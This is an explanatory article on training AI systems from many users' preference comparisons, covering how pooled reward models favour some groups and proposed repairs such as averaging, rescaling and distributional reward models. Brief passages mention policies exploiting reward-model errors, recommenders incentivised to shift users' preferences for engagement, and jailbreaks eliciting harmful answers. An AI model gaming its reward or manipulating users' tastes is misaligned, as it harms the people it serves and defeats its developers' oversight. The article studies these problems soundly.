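# Reward learning when users' preferences differ and some are easier to satisfy

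## Reward learning from many users, and why some preferences are easier to satisfy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can specify in advance what good output is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to turn a fluent text generator into a helpful assistant. Recommender systems and robots learn from human feedback in related ways. The judgements come from many people with different preferences. For example, one user may want a two-sentence answer while another wants the full derivation. Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others, so the same training effort can earn high rewards from one group of users and low rewards from another. Researchers disagree about whether this inequality distorts what a system learns, and part of the disagreement comes from treating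 several kinds of inequality as one.

### The two stages of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the usual procedure to statisticians. The developer starts with a language model already trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. Annotators then see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. In the paper's example from PRISM, a public collection of such feedback, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator chose the second.

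From a large set of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score for how good the response is. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

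The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while an option whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable. Since only differences enter the formula, adding 10 to every reward would not change any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore provide information only about differences in reward, not its absolute level. Liu and colleagues stress this point, and much of the discussion below depends on it.

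In the second stage the developer trains the policy, which is the system seen as a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible response a probability. The aim is to raise the average reward while keeping the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model and that no user likes.

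Neither formula specifies whose reward $r$ is. Suppose the population contains several user types, each a set of users who share one reward function. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), most pipelines fit one reward model to everybody, which averages over conflicting preferences and so favours the majority. When developers also keep no record of who made each comparison, the result is a pooled reward model. The concern about easily satisfied preferences is separate, because it could arise even between two groups of the same size.

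Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) write in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that users who prefer concise responses are easy to satisfy and yield high rewards, while users who prefer highly technical, domain-specific responses are hard to satisfy and consistently yield low ones. (Their remedy, P-GRPO, rescales each group's rewards against that group's own history.) They give no data for this contrast, which is an illustration, as are the average rewards of 0.8 for a majority and 0.3 for a minority in their opening diagram. The contrast is plausible, but a specialist might be delighted by any competent answer, and a user who prefers concise responses might reject everything over forty words. Which of them is harder to satisfy depends on why the rewards differ.

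### Why rewards differ between users

Sometimes the starting model already behaves the way one user likes. The KL penalty then favours that user, because it penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and satisfying that user takes little movement. Studies of prompting provide evidence that models are easier to steer in some directions than others. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, put statements typical of a trait, such as conscientiousness or its opposite, in a model's instructions and then asked it yes-or-no questions about that trait. They measured how far the answers moved relative to how far they could have moved. Many models of the time had limited range, partly because their unprompted behaviour was already skewed and partly because steering worked better in one direction than the other. *Direction-Flipped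 Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), a newer study of moral dilemmas, reports that models with a clear leaning are generally easier to steer further towards the option they already favour, though there are exceptions, including some models with very strong leanings. Both studies changed only the prompts, not the models' weights, so they support the point about training only by analogy.

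In recommender systems, one reason some preferences are easier to satisfy is that more content is available for them, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A film service with four thousand thrillers and nine silent comedies can offer a thriller fan a new film every night of the year, but it will run out of films for a fan of silent comedies within a fortnight.

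A second reason, from Carroll and colleagues, is that strong tastes produce more engagement than neutral ones. In their model, a user's preferences form a vector $u$, an item's features form a vector $x$, and the value of the item to the user is the product $u^\top x$. Doubling the strength of the user's tastes therefore doubles both the engagement from a well-chosen item and the harm from a badly chosen one.

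Preferences also differ in how many responses would satisfy them. Almost any friendly paragraph will satisfy a user who wants only that, but a response to a user who also wants plain English, two worked examples and no jargon can fail in four ways. Benchmarks of instruction following show how quickly pass rates fall as requirements are added. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with up to three format requirements, where a response passes only if it meets all of them. For most models, the pass rate with three requirements was about a third of the rate with one. Conversation length had no detectable effect.

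Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve requirements at once, such as word counts and forbidden letters. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. (The 5.7% is far above 0.41 to the eighth power, which is under 0.1%, presumably because it averages over models and requirements of very unequal difficulty.) The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all the requirements less than half the time once there were seven, and twelve of the fifteen models reached that point at three or fewer. These results show that narrow targets are hard to hit, but because a program set the requirements, they don't show whether real users with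 narrow tastes are common.

A reward can also be low because the scorer fails to recognise success. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with the opinions of demographic groups on controversial subjects and found a poor match for several groups. Some of this mismatch may arise before any human feedback is collected. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models differ systematically in their values. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data.

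Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and had Skywork, a public reward model, score the same response under both. Scores were about 0.24 higher under the prompts that mentioned a white or a male person. Responses also earned a bonus under the prompt that had produced them, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The constant 0.24 cancels because every response to a given prompt receives it, but the bonus varies between responses, so it teaches the policy to tailor its answers to the group.

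Finally, some people habitually give higher ratings than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 assessments of film-recommendation dialogues from 124 crowd workers, who rated 18 qualities on a five-point scale. A statistical model that ignored differences between raters found no reliable difference between dialogues on 17 of the 18 qualities. When the model adjusted for each rater's strictness, it found a consistent signal on all 18. The raters agreed somewhat on which dialogues were better, but much less on what scores to give them. Even their agreement on order was modest, with a coefficient between 0.14 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the workers judged other people's conversations, the study isolates strictness as a habit of the rater and doesn't measure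 how well a system met the workers' own wishes.

### Level, spread and ceiling

Three quantities help distinguish these causes. A user's reward level is the average reward the user gives the system's current responses. The reward spread is how much the user's reward varies between responses. The reward ceiling is the highest average reward that any achievable policy could get from that user. A preference is easy to satisfy when ordinary effort leads to a high reward level, and hard when it leads to a low one.

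A generous rater has a higher level and a higher ceiling than a strict one, with the same spread. Strong tastes widen the spread. A thin catalogue lowers the ceiling, which training cannot raise. A narrow preference lowers the level but may leave the ceiling high. Xu and colleagues, for instance, kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which could include tasks it usually failed. When reward is either 0 or 1, the level determines the spread. If a share $p$ of responses passes, the level is $p$ and the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The spread is therefore 0.3 at a pass rate of either 10% or 90%, and 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%.

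A small example shows how each quantity affects the outcome. Two users ask the same question, and the system can give a short answer, a technical one, or a mixed one that opens with a summary and adds some detail. It cannot tell the users apart, so it must give both the same answer.

| | Short | Mixed | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy user's reward | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Hard user's reward | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
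| Sum | 1.00 | **1.05** | 0.95 |
| Sum after adding 1 to the easy user's rewards | 2.00 | **2.05** | 1.95 |
| Sum after doubling the easy user's rewards | **1.90** | 1.85 | 1.50 |

If the system currently gives each answer a third of the time, the easy user's level is 0.75 and the hard user's is 0.25. Their ceilings are 0.90 and 0.40. Even the easy user's least favourite answer earns more than the hard user's favourite. The mixed answer still has the highest sum, and it is a reasonable compromise, though nobody's first choice. The large gap in level does the hard user no harm because the two spreads are close, at 0.15 and 0.12.

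Adding 1 to all of the easy user's rewards widens the gap in level from 0.50 to 1.50 but doesn't change which answer is chosen. Doubling the rewards instead makes the short answer win. Doubling raises both the level and the spread, but the larger spread changes the result. Subtracting 0.75 from each doubled reward returns the level to 0.75, and the short answer still wins, by 1.15 to 1.10.

The general argument takes two lines. Let user type $i$ have weight $w_i$ and reward $r_i$, and let the system maximise the weighted sum of average rewards. Add a constant $c_i$ to each type's rewards and rescale them by a factor $a_i$:

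$$\sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[a_i r_i(y) + c_i\big] = \sum_i (w_i a_i) \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_i(y)\big] + \sum_i w_i c_i$$

The last term does not contain the policy, so the constants cannot affect which policy is best, with or without a KL penalty. The factors $a_i$ can, because they multiply the weights. Doubling a user's rewards has the same effect as counting that user twice, and in the example any factor above 1.5 changes which policy is best.

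When a shared policy is chosen by a plain average, a user whose rewards are all higher by the same amount does not bias the choice, but a user whose rewards vary more between policies does. Whether this is truly a bias depends on what the larger spread represents. If the easy user has twice as much at stake, a sum of benefits should count that user double. If the user just tends to give more extreme scores, the extra weight is an accident of measurement that people can learn to exploit. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point to online rating systems, where users may give extreme scores to pull the total towards their own view.

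Comparisons also do not show how high a user's rewards are overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the easy user picks the short answer over the technical one 59% of the time because the rewards differ by 0.35. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves that figure unchanged, while doubling them raises it to 67%. A claim that one group's rewards are higher than another's therefore needs evidence other than pairwise choices, such as star ratings, clicks or a pass-or-fail check. The absolute scores of a reward model trained on comparisons are not enough because, as Demir and colleagues point out, they have no guaranteed common scale across prompts.

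### When the level does matter

The argument above assumes a sum, a fixed population and exact optimisation, and the level comes back in when any of these fails.

A welfare rule combines the values a policy has for different users into one number to maximise. Adding them up is one such rule. Another is maximin, which uses only the lowest value. In the example, maximin selects the technical answer, which gives the hard user 0.40, compared with 0.25 or 0.10 from the alternatives. If the hard user kept the same preferences but rated more generously, adding 1 to every score, the easy user would have the lowest reward for each answer, and maximin would select the short answer instead.

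Training procedures also rarely use raw rewards. They reinforce each response in proportion to its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, often divided by the spread of the rewards. Suppose both users share one baseline, the average of all six rewards, 0.50. Every answer to the easy user then has a positive advantage, including the technical answer that this user likes least, and every answer to the hard user has a negative one. Over enough samples the error averages out, because subtracting a constant from the rewards for one prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. Actual training draws a limited number of responses per prompt and caps the size of each update, so the error may not average out fully. Dividing by a shared spread causes another problem. The spread across all six rewards is 0.28, roughly double the spread for either user alone, and nearly all of the excess comes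 from the gap between the two users' reward levels. Dividing by this larger spread weakens the training signal from both users, compared with prompts where users' reward levels match.

The assumption of a fixed population is the one most likely to fail outside the laboratory. The term $\sum_i w_i c_i$ drops out of the formula only because the weights do not depend on the policy, and they do depend on it if the system can influence who its users are. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) models people who choose between platforms partly out of habit and partly by how well each platform serves them, so how well a system serves a group affects how many of that group remain to supply data. The term also matters if the system can influence what users want. If the hard user's tastes became a copy of the easy user's, the best achievable total would rise from 1.05 to 1.80, a gain of 0.75.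 With the extra 1 on the easy user's rewards, the gain would be 1.75. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-run engagement have an incentive to cause shifts of this kind.

Researchers have proposed five ways to train on rewards like these. Some would use a single averaged reward for everyone, arguing that an average already ignores differences in level and that the mixed answer is a fair result. Wang and colleagues would rescale each group's rewards, so that training judges a response against the rewards that group usually gives. Others would put the worst-served group first and accept some loss to users who are doing well, which in the example means choosing the technical answer. Researchers who distrust the size of rewards would compare users only by how they rank the responses. Still others would train a separate policy for each user, giving one short answers and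 the other technical answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to make this practical by inferring a new person's reward function from a handful of comparisons.

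## The view that one averaged reward should serve everyone

If one policy has to serve everybody, the natural target is the average of the users' rewards. Maximizing that average leads to the same choice however generously each user scores. People who hold this view accept the target but object to the usual way of estimating it. They argue that a pooled reward model does not learn the average, and that its errors fall on users with a lot at stake.

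### The case for the average

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who needs a single policy, either because the developer can't tell a user's type at the time of use or because a shared standard of truth or safety should take priority over personal taste. The developer must combine the rewards that all the user types give a response into one score, and many formulas could do that.

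They start from the fact that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each type's rewards are known only up to an added constant. They argue that a sensible formula should therefore rank the responses in the same order whichever constants the developer picks. Maximin fails this test because, in the example of the easy and the hard user, adding 1 to the hard user's scores changed which response it selected.

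Write $f$ for the formula and $\mathbf{r}(y)$ for the list of rewards that the types give response $y$. If the order has to survive any list of constants $\mathbf{c}$, and the set of possible responses is rich enough, then the gain from swapping one response for another can depend only on the difference $\mathbf{d}$ between their reward lists, whatever the list $\mathbf{r}$ that the swap starts from:

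$$f(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{d})-f(\mathbf{r})=g(\mathbf{d})$$

The gains from two swaps in a row add up, so $g(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e})=g(\mathbf{d})+g(\mathbf{e})$. Under mild conditions such as continuity, only linear functions satisfy this, so $f$ must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. That rules out maximin and the Nash welfare rule, which multiplies rewards together. Counting each person once then gives the plain average, and any other weights would need a justification.

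*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) adopts the same target and justifies it with a 1955 theorem from economics by John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

The argument from constants applies only to comparison data. A developer who also has star ratings or a pass-or-fail check knows something about reward levels, so maximin may be well defined. The argument also doesn't settle how much weight each person should get. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

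Averaging rewards also assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model infers how much someone has at stake from how consistently they choose, with a reward difference of 1 meaning that they pick the better response 73% of the time. An equal average therefore gives the most influence to the people who choose most consistently. Someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly will look like someone with little at stake, and comparisons alone can't correct this.

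### What a pooled reward model learns instead

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model converges to. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. Their result involves the Borda count of a response, which is its average chance of beating another response when a random user compares them:

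$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}P(y\succ y')$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of responses and $P$ averages over all users. The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their rank on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count. Training a policy on that model pushes the policy towards the response with the highest Borda count, which need not have the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

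The gap between the two comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose 60% of users favour response A over response B by 2 reward units, and 40% favour B by 4. The average favours B:

$$0.6\times 2-0.4\times 4=-0.4$$

But the chance that a random user chooses A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.018\approx 0.54$$

So a pooled reward model puts A ahead by about 0.14. An error that looks small in the reward model can become large in the policy. If the policy starts at an even split and the KL penalty has weight $\beta=0.1$, it will give A 81% of the time after training on the pooled reward, but 2% of the time after training on the true average.

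The minority loses because a person can't choose an option more than 100% of the time. The first units of reward difference change how often a person chooses an option a lot, and later units hardly change it.

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the preferred response | Lead over 50%, per reward unit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Just over 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.05 |

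If the minority cared a thousand times more, the share of choices for A would only fall from 53.6% to 52.8%. For B to win under pooling, people who favour it by 4 units would have to make up more than 44% of the population, whereas a little over a third would be enough under the average.

This matters most for users who are satisfied by few responses. Suppose there are twenty possible responses and only one is useful to specialists, who value it 10 units above the rest. Everyone else mildly prefers each of the other nineteen, by 2 units. In the Borda count, each specialist gives the useful response a lead of 0.50 over any other, and each of the other users gives it a deficit of 0.38. Specialists have five times as much at stake but only about 1.3 times the influence. Even if they make up 40% of users, the pooled model ranks the response they need last, although its average reward is 2.8 units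 above the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

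Pooling does not work against hard-to-satisfy users as such. The logistic curve compresses large differences in reward, so a user's loss depends on how widely their rewards are spread, not on how high or low they are. An easily pleased user with one strong aversion can lose a lot, while a user who finds every response about equally poor has little to lose. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users prefer one response by half a unit and the other 10% find it offensive, scoring it 10.5 units below the alternative. The offensive response has the lower average reward but wins 56% of comparisons.

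Pooling can also favour a response that no group strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium summaries. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons with either, so the pooled model ranks them first.

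One argument for compression is that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Compression also caps each person's influence, which limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating. But people still have an incentive to lie. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival below responses the voter actually likes less.

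Pooling sometimes gets the order right. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled order matches the order by average reward when users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each, so that disagreement acts like ordinary noise. User types break this condition, because someone who wants technical detail wants it in every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled order can be wrong even when most feedback favours the response with the higher average reward in every pair.

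### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

The pooled ranking from a Borda count can also change if the developer collects comparisons against a different mix of responses, even when nobody's preferences have changed. The average of users' rewards doesn't depend on that mix.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the mix of answer options in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's reward for each option, then varied how often each option would appear. For 306 questions, about a fifth, some mix changed the ranking, and for 136 it changed the top option. Half of those 306 rankings changed when less than 23% of the sampling probability moved between options. A shift of this size was enough to change the top option on a question about buying an electric car.

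These numbers come from applying a model of choice to survey answers, since nobody compared the options in pairs. They also show that for four questions in five, no change in the mix would have altered the ranking. Still, developers choose which responses to show annotators based on cost and convenience, and few would expect that choice to determine whose preferences prevail.

### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

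A better algorithm can't recover the average from the same data. In both the 60/40 population and one where everybody favours A by 0.14, a random user picks A 53.6% of the time. If each person answers once, anonymously, the two datasets look identical, even though the average favours B in the first population and A in the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for users who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry. In one of their proofs, they multiply the rewards of any population by 100 and add indifferent users until the original people are 1% of the total. The average reward of every response is unchanged, but almost all the answers are now random. A larger multiplier makes the data even less informative, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to beat guessing for every population.

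Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility this can cost. They define the distortion of a method as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users could end up with a fifth of what was possible. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The number $\kappa$ measures how decisive choices are. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

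Setting $\kappa=4$ reproduces the 60/40 example. The majority values A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. The average utility of A is then 0.3 and that of B is 0.4, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33. The general bounds, for unlimited data, are worse:

| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one anonymous comparison per user | At least $\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}=\big(\tfrac12+o(1)\big)\kappa$ |
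| Pooled reward, no KL limit | Between $(1-o(1))\,\kappa$ and $O(\kappa^2)$ |
| Pooled reward, with a KL limit | At least $e^{\Omega(\kappa)}$, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

When there are many possible responses, every method that uses such data must lose a factor of about half of $\kappa$ on some population. The term $o(1)$ vanishes as $\kappa$ grows. A pooled reward model with no limit on how far the policy may move can lose about twice that factor, but never more than its square. With $\kappa=10$, the unavoidable factor is 5, and pooling can lose at most a factor of 25. The 5 is the 0.25 in the first row of the table of reward differences divided by the 0.05 in the last row, so the flattening of the logistic curve accounts for the whole factor. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to match or beat any rival policy, achieves the unavoidable factor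 exactly.

When the policy must stay near its starting point, the loss from pooling can grow exponentially. The proof uses three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Most comparisons involve $c$, which the majority likes a lot but the starting policy almost never gives. The policy can't move far enough to produce $c$, so it effectively chooses between $a$, which the majority likes a little, and $b$, which only a tiny minority likes. Because the data contain few direct comparisons of $a$ with $b$, the reward model scores them mainly by how they do against $c$, where the minority's strong support gives $b$ a slight edge. The policy therefore moves to $b$, although $a$ has a far higher average.

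Gölz and colleagues point out that this construction relies on a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the starting policy gives. They leave open how bad pooling can get when the two match. These are also worst-case results, which don't measure how much any deployed system loses.

The ratio also makes distortion look milder when some users are easy to satisfy. If 0.5 is added to both of the majority's utilities in the 60/40 example, the averages become 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.17. But A's average is still 0.1 below B's, and the minority still loses as much as before when A is chosen.

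### Repairs that record who answered

Since anonymity causes the problem, one remedy is to record which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that even two answers per person help. If each person judged A against B twice, independently, the results would distinguish the two populations that looked identical. A person in the 60/40 population would choose A both times in 47% of cases, compared with 29% if everybody favoured A by 0.14.

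The method doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair of responses twice, which helps because people tend to repeat their first answer. It fits a model to pairs of answers that the same person gave to different questions, then uses that model to predict two independent answers to one question. It uses this prediction to estimate how much reward differences vary between users, and corrects the DPO objective for that variation. The correction is an approximation that adds one more term of a Taylor series, so it becomes less reliable when users differ widely. In a simulation with three user types, uncorrected DPO favoured responses midway between the types, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward. Corrections stronger than the theory prescribes moved it closer still.

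With an answer from every user type on every pair, the developer can learn the average exactly, at least in the limit of unlimited data. The trick is to train only on the pairs where all types agree. Suppose a panel has three people who favour A by 2 and two who favour B by 4, and they answer independently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of unanimous votes for A to unanimous votes for B is

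$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=e^{3\times 2-2\times 4}=e^{-2}$$

Unanimous panels therefore favour B by about 7 to 1. Dividing the exponent by the five panel members gives $-0.4$, the true average difference.

Such a panel is unanimous about once in 540 attempts, so each usable verdict requires around 2,700 individual answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly cannot avoid this waste. With more than three user types, any such training objective that is guaranteed to find the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

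The researchers tested the idea on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, using conversations from Anthropic's public feedback dataset. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled answers agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed on 93.9%. For policies trained with DPO, using unanimous verdicts raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers built the unanimous dataset by resampling the simulated answers to each pair until all three types agreed. Both methods therefore had a label for every pair, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra answers needed to reach agreement. The results do show that pooling works fairly well when users differ only in the length they prefer.

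In practice, the authors suggest fitting a separate reward model for each user type, averaging the scores, and using the result to relabel the comparisons. This method makes use of disagreements, but it requires knowing each annotator's type and training several models. Under further assumptions, rankings of three responses can reveal hidden types even in anonymous data.

### Repairs that keep the data anonymous

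The alternative is to leave the data as they are and make an assumption about the population. Aouad and colleagues assume that users' preferences are symmetric around the average, so for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. In any pair, the response with the higher average reward then wins more than half of the comparisons. The developer can ignore the exact percentages, which the logistic curve distorts, and use only which response the majority preferred.

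Their sign estimator does this by changing the training objective. Ordinary fitting scores a model higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones, while the sign estimator counts only how many choices the model predicts correctly. Maximizing that count exactly is computationally intractable in general, so in practice the researchers use a smooth approximation. The estimator recovers the order of the average rewards but not their size. When reward is a linear function of a response's features, it recovers the direction of the average preference, and its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times the data.

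Aouad and colleagues' explanation of why pooling fails fits the 60/40 example well. They show that, when features are normally distributed, pooled fitting computes a weighted average that weights each user by the average variance of their choices. Users who waver between responses therefore get much more weight than users who always know what they want, whose weight is near zero.

The estimator was tested on 200 people simulated with GPT-4o-mini. The model was given each person's real answers to a long survey and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one response to another. At 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator cut the angle between the estimated and true average preference from 63° to 41°, and cut disagreement with the true average on individual pairs from 12% to 8%. A rival method that used people's identities to sort them into two groups improved on pooling but did worse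 than the sign estimator, and it got worse with three or five groups. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it. But the simulated people were fairly alike, with preference probabilities that differed by 10 percentage points on average.

The sign estimator follows the majority, so in the 60/40 example it would choose A, the same mistake that pooling makes. Its symmetry assumption fails there because the majority sits 2.4 units above the average and the minority 3.6 units below it. A small group with unusually high stakes creates this kind of asymmetry, so the assumption is least safe for the users whom pooling treats worst.

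Another group of methods has the reward model predict a spread of opinion as well as a score. The version that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and treats the chance of preferring one response to another as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They trained it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they withheld from the model which standard applied to which pair. The model attributed 53% of the variation in reward to the responses themselves, compared with 89% when it saw only the helpfulness data and 77% when it saw only the harmlessness data. So it could detect that the combined data mixed two standards.

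A related version, which predicts a full distribution of scores, also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of test cases. Scoring each response by the pessimistic end of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This scoring suits safety, but it no longer reflects the average preference. It favours responses that nobody minds, so it may give a low score to a response that a minority badly needs but others dislike.

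These models don't determine a unique mean and standard deviation for each response, because the formula gives the same result if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number, or if a constant is added to every mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix both problems by adding two labels to each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. This calculation assumes that opinions of a response follow a bell curve, which they don't when the population is divided into two camps.

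The reward models were based on a small Llama model, trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 72% for an ordinary reward model, 73% for one that predicted variance without the extra labels, and 78% to 82% for versions that used the labels. On another benchmark, PPE-P, at least one version with the labels scored lower than the ordinary model, at 58.2% against 59.3%. Policies trained on the new reward models also held up better during long training, as measured by a separate reward model.

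Fang and colleagues generated the extra labels with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek models acting as judges, rather than collecting them from users. The reward models they compared against did not get these labels, so part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger judge. Asking users whether a response was good enough would supply the information about reward levels that comparisons lack, but a strict rater and a badly served one could both answer no.

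## The view that each group's rewards should be rescaled

An average settles which reward to maximise, but how much a policy learns from each response depends on how the training algorithm scales the rewards. People who hold this view think a policy should learn as much from a good answer for a hard-to-satisfy user as from a good answer for an easy one. They would therefore judge each reward against what is usual for the group that gave it. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, rewards average 0.3 for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. A response that earns 0.5 from the minority is far better than those users normally get, but it scores lower than almost anything written for the majority.

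The setting also differs from that of the averaging view, where everyone gets the same answer. Here the developer knows each user's group during training and describes the user in the prompt, so one policy can learn to give specialists technical answers and other people short ones. Users compete instead for influence over the shared model's weights.

### The case for a common scale

Rescaling means subtracting a group's mean reward from each of its rewards and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so any constant added to all the group's rewards, or positive number multiplying them, cancels out. In the example of the easy and hard users, dividing each user's rewards by that user's spread keeps the mixed answer ranked highest, however much the easy user inflates every score.

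However, rescaling can exaggerate weak preferences. A user who scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 gets the same influence as one who scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, even if the first user barely cares which answer comes back. Rescaling assumes that one standard deviation of reward is worth the same to everyone, whereas the averaging view assumes this about one unit of reward. It is impossible to tell from the rewards alone which assumption is right.

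### How P-GRPO works

P-GRPO modifies GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, GRPO samples a set of $G$ responses and scores them. It then computes the advantage of response $i$ from its reward $R_i$:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes responses that score above their set's average more likely and the rest less likely.

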